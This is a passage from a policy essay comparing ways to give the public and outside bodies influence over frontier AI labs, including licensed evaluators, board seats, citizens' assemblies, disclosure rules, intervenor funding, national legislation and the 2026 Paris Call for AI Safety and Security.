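### A chokepoint for every interest group

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, raised a different objection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He worried that a central AI regulator would become a "legal chokepoint". If one agency controlled every advanced model, every profession that AI threatens would have a reason to lobby it. Lawyers, for example, might ask it to require a licensed lawyer to check any legal advice a chatbot gives. Lawyers would keep their fees, and millions of people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose a cheap alternative.

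Ball accepted that these groups have a right to defend their interests. But he thought choosing between them and consumers was a political decision that legislators should make openly instead of leaving it to an agency that is supposed to be technical. He also doubted that a government agency could do the job well. The office that enforces American controls on chip exports has support from both parties, yet it is short of money and relies on outdated computer systems.

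The best reply is to limit what the agency may regulate. Amodei proposed compulsory testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An agency restricted to these subjects could not require lawyers to check contracts. Congress could widen the agency's powers later, but the professions would then have to persuade Congress in public, as Ball wanted. Legislators also face pressure from lobbyists, however.

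Ball's argument also applies to politicians. A president could use the same chokepoint to reward friendly labs and punish others. Amodei asked for protection against political favouritism, which his company had good reason to want after its dispute with the Trump administration.

### Proposals and who would benefit

The main proposals would give different people a way to influence the labs.

| Proposal | What outsiders could do | Who would fill the role |
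|---|---|---|
| Licensed evaluators | Inspect models, and perhaps stop a release | Specialists chosen by a regulator or by the lab |
| Seats on boards and trusts | Vote on company decisions | Employees, or people named by public bodies |
| Citizens' assemblies | Recommend or decide a rule | Residents chosen by lot |
| Disclosure | See who met whom and who paid | Journalists, researchers and campaigners |
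| Independent funding | Hire experts and lawyers | Civil society groups |
| Legislation | Bind every lab | Elected politicians and the agencies they create |

### Who appoints the evaluators?

METR's staff now work inside Anthropic, but at the company's invitation. Ball's proposal would make such arrangements more formal. The government would license several private bodies to certify labs, and labs that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

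Competition between these bodies would avoid a single chokepoint, but it creates a real risk of a race to the lowest standard, which Ball included safeguards against. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Ball's scheme could also weaken lawsuits, one of the few tools that outsiders have used successfully. OpenAI blamed Adam Raine's death partly on his misuse of ChatGPT, and a certified lab might be able to use that argument to end a similar case early.

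Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as his model. The agency's history shows why it matters who picks the inspectors. The FAA let Boeing choose its own employees to do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for such work.

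Nuclear power offers a better precedent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, and moves them after several years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Plant owners pay for much of this through fees, but they cannot choose the inspectors or send them away. Evaluators with the same status at a lab could publish an unwelcome finding without risking their access. Most would be technical specialists with the same background as the people they inspect, so this would protect the public without giving it a say in what labs build.

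### Seats on boards and trusts

German law gives employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 German employees, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Smaller companies with more than 500 employees usually have to give them a third. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a 1994 reform that removed the one-third requirement for some new companies, and found that employees' seats had no effect on wages and, if anything, increased investment. These findings are evidence against the fear that worker directors would ruin a company, but they also suggest that a minority of seats changes little.

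Worker directors at a frontier lab might represent the public poorly, because many employees own shares and most accept the company's strategy. They would be more useful for protecting colleagues who raise safety concerns, since managers would find it harder to ignore a director than a junior researcher.

German broadcasting has a precedent for seats that represent the wider public. ZDF, a national public broadcaster, has a television council whose members come from churches, unions, employers' associations and other groups named in law. The council sets guidelines for programmes and elects the head of the broadcaster. In 2014 the constitutional court limited politicians and other representatives of the state to a third of the seats because they held too many.

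Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could adopt a similar arrangement without creating a new body. A union federation, a consumer group and a scientific academy could each appoint one trustee, instead of the trustees choosing all their own successors. This would give people outside the company's circle some power, but not much as long as the founders and employees could vote together to overrule the trust.

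### Assemblies with a binding remit

Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot to match the population, so campaigners and enthusiasts cannot dominate it as they can an open consultation. Labs have run their own consultations, some with representative samples, but all left every decision to the company. Lin calls it "democracy washing" when describing such exercises as democratic shields them from scrutiny. She asks who sets the questions, at what stage of development people are consulted, and whether anyone will follow their answers.

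In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked 160 residents, nearly all chosen by lot, to study voting systems, and promised beforehand to put any change they recommended to a referendum. The government could not drop or rewrite the proposal. In 2005 nearly 58% of voters supported it, just short of the 60% the rules required, so the old system stayed.

President Macron of France was less careful, promising to pass on the proposals of a 150-member citizens' convention on climate "without filter". His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and in 2021 the members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

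An assembly on AI would therefore need a narrow question and a written promise about what will be done with its answer. It could decide, for instance, what evidence of safety a lab must publish before letting AI systems design their successors without human review. A legislature could promise to vote on the answer by a fixed date. A lab could make a similar promise, but it could also withdraw that promise, and competitors that hadn't made one would gain an advantage.

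### Open records and independent money

Ireland's lobbying register, which began in 2015, reveals more than American lobbying reports do, because lobbyists must state the results they sought and which officials they contacted. A similar American rule would have shown which companies wanted tighter limits on chip exports and which wanted looser ones. It would not cover safety researchers or investors who lobby a chief executive, because the law lets companies keep such conversations private.

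Since 2013, American makers of drugs and medical devices have had to report most payments to doctors, and the government publishes the records. A comparable rule could make it easier to trace donations from labs and their employees to the organisations that assess the labs. Disclosure costs little, but it only helps if somebody has time to read the records.

Zimmermann therefore wants stronger journalism and civil society, which she thinks can turn technical decisions into questions the public can argue about. Her example is police software from the American company Palantir. German states use it under names such as HessenData and VeRA, so citizens may not realise a foreign company is involved.

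Campaigners also need staff who can stay in contact with decision-makers. In *Levers of Power in the Field of AI*, Mackenzie, Punj and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 decision-makers in government, business, universities and civil society. Many were easy to contact, but few dealt regularly with interest groups outside their own institution. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but the finding suggests that contacting a decision-maker once is much easier than building a relationship.

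California has a good way to pay for this. Consumer groups that take part in cases before the state's utilities regulator can claim back reasonable costs if they made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. The utilities pay, but the regulator decides who qualifies, so a company cannot favor groups that are friendly to it. The same system could pay for a union or patients' group to hire an AI expert, and it would reduce civil society's dependence on Coefficient Giving and on donations from Anthropic's staff. But groups have to pay their costs first, and the system only works if a regulator is holding proceedings they can join.

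### Ordinary legislation

Most of these proposals need a law behind them, since a lab can abandon anything it adopts voluntarily. Elected politicians can act on a new technology, as San Francisco's legislators did in 2019. They banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition, and required public input and their own approval before a department bought other surveillance tools. Lin cites the law as an attempt to involve the public before officials deploy a system.

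Democratic control can also lead to looser rules. In March 2024, San Francisco voters approved a measure that lets the police try new surveillance tools for up to a year before asking for approval. Voters could likewise choose looser rules for AI, even though some people support public control because they expect it to make AI safer.

Amodei's federal proposal goes much further than the disclosure laws Anthropic supported in 2025. It would let officials block or reverse the release of a model that failed an independent test, and he suggested that stricter controls might be necessary if AI came to threaten humanity as a whole. Anthropic already lets outsiders test its models, so the law would require more change from some of its rivals. The proposal would give the public more influence over the labs than any other current proposal, but most of the direct influence would go to officials and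 technical experts. Congress could correct this by adding California's system of funding to the same law.

### Whom national solutions leave out

American companies own all five leading labs, so Congress could regulate them all. But only Americans can vote for members of Congress, and an engineered virus or a cyberattack could also harm people in other countries. Seger and colleagues list this as a limit of existing democratic institutions.

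In November 2026 President Macron tried to build a wider coalition. About 50 people joined a meeting held partly by video on 9 November, according to Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), but the European Union had no official representative. The result was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the first signatories:

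| Group | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Countries | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia |
| Nonprofits | AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero, SaferAI |

The six countries have about 140 million people, less than 2% of the world's population. Neither the United States nor China signed. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting but were not among the first signatories. Sierra Leone was the only African country whose leader attended. Bahrain is a monarchy with tight limits on political opposition, so its signature is weak evidence of what Bahrainis want. Three of the four nonprofits work mainly on AI safety, and the fourth, Ifri, is a French foreign policy think tank. No union, consumer group or religious organisation signed.

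The text does contain promises that could help people elsewhere. Developers agreed to make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their models, and to set up ways to shut them down. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will also publish non-sensitive test results in a shared public archive, and politicians will clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm that crosses borders. If that led to a right to compensation, someone in Kenya could use it without having helped write the rules. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French announcement gave no timetable and no penalties.

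Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to develop within a year a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. He added that the UN, like the world's financial and trade institutions, still reflected the world of 1945, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

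Guterres has also recognised that including everyone could be slow. In September he said an AI summit would need governments, companies, scientists and civil society "on board". But Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported that he also wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to contact one another and agree on some common guardrails. If those countries settle the main rules first, the others may only be able to accept or reject them.

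One compromise is the model used in aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets safety standards through a council of 36 elected by its members. Some seats go to the countries most important in air transport, some to those that contribute most to air navigation, and the rest to countries that ensure every major region is represented. Countries can depart from a standard if they notify the organisation, so it cannot force a powerful state to obey. A similar council for AI would at least give poorer countries votes on the standards before they took effect.

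The US and Chinese governments would both have to want such a body, and Trump has shown little interest in further cooperation with China. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and the UN had not yet chosen his successor when he set the deadline.
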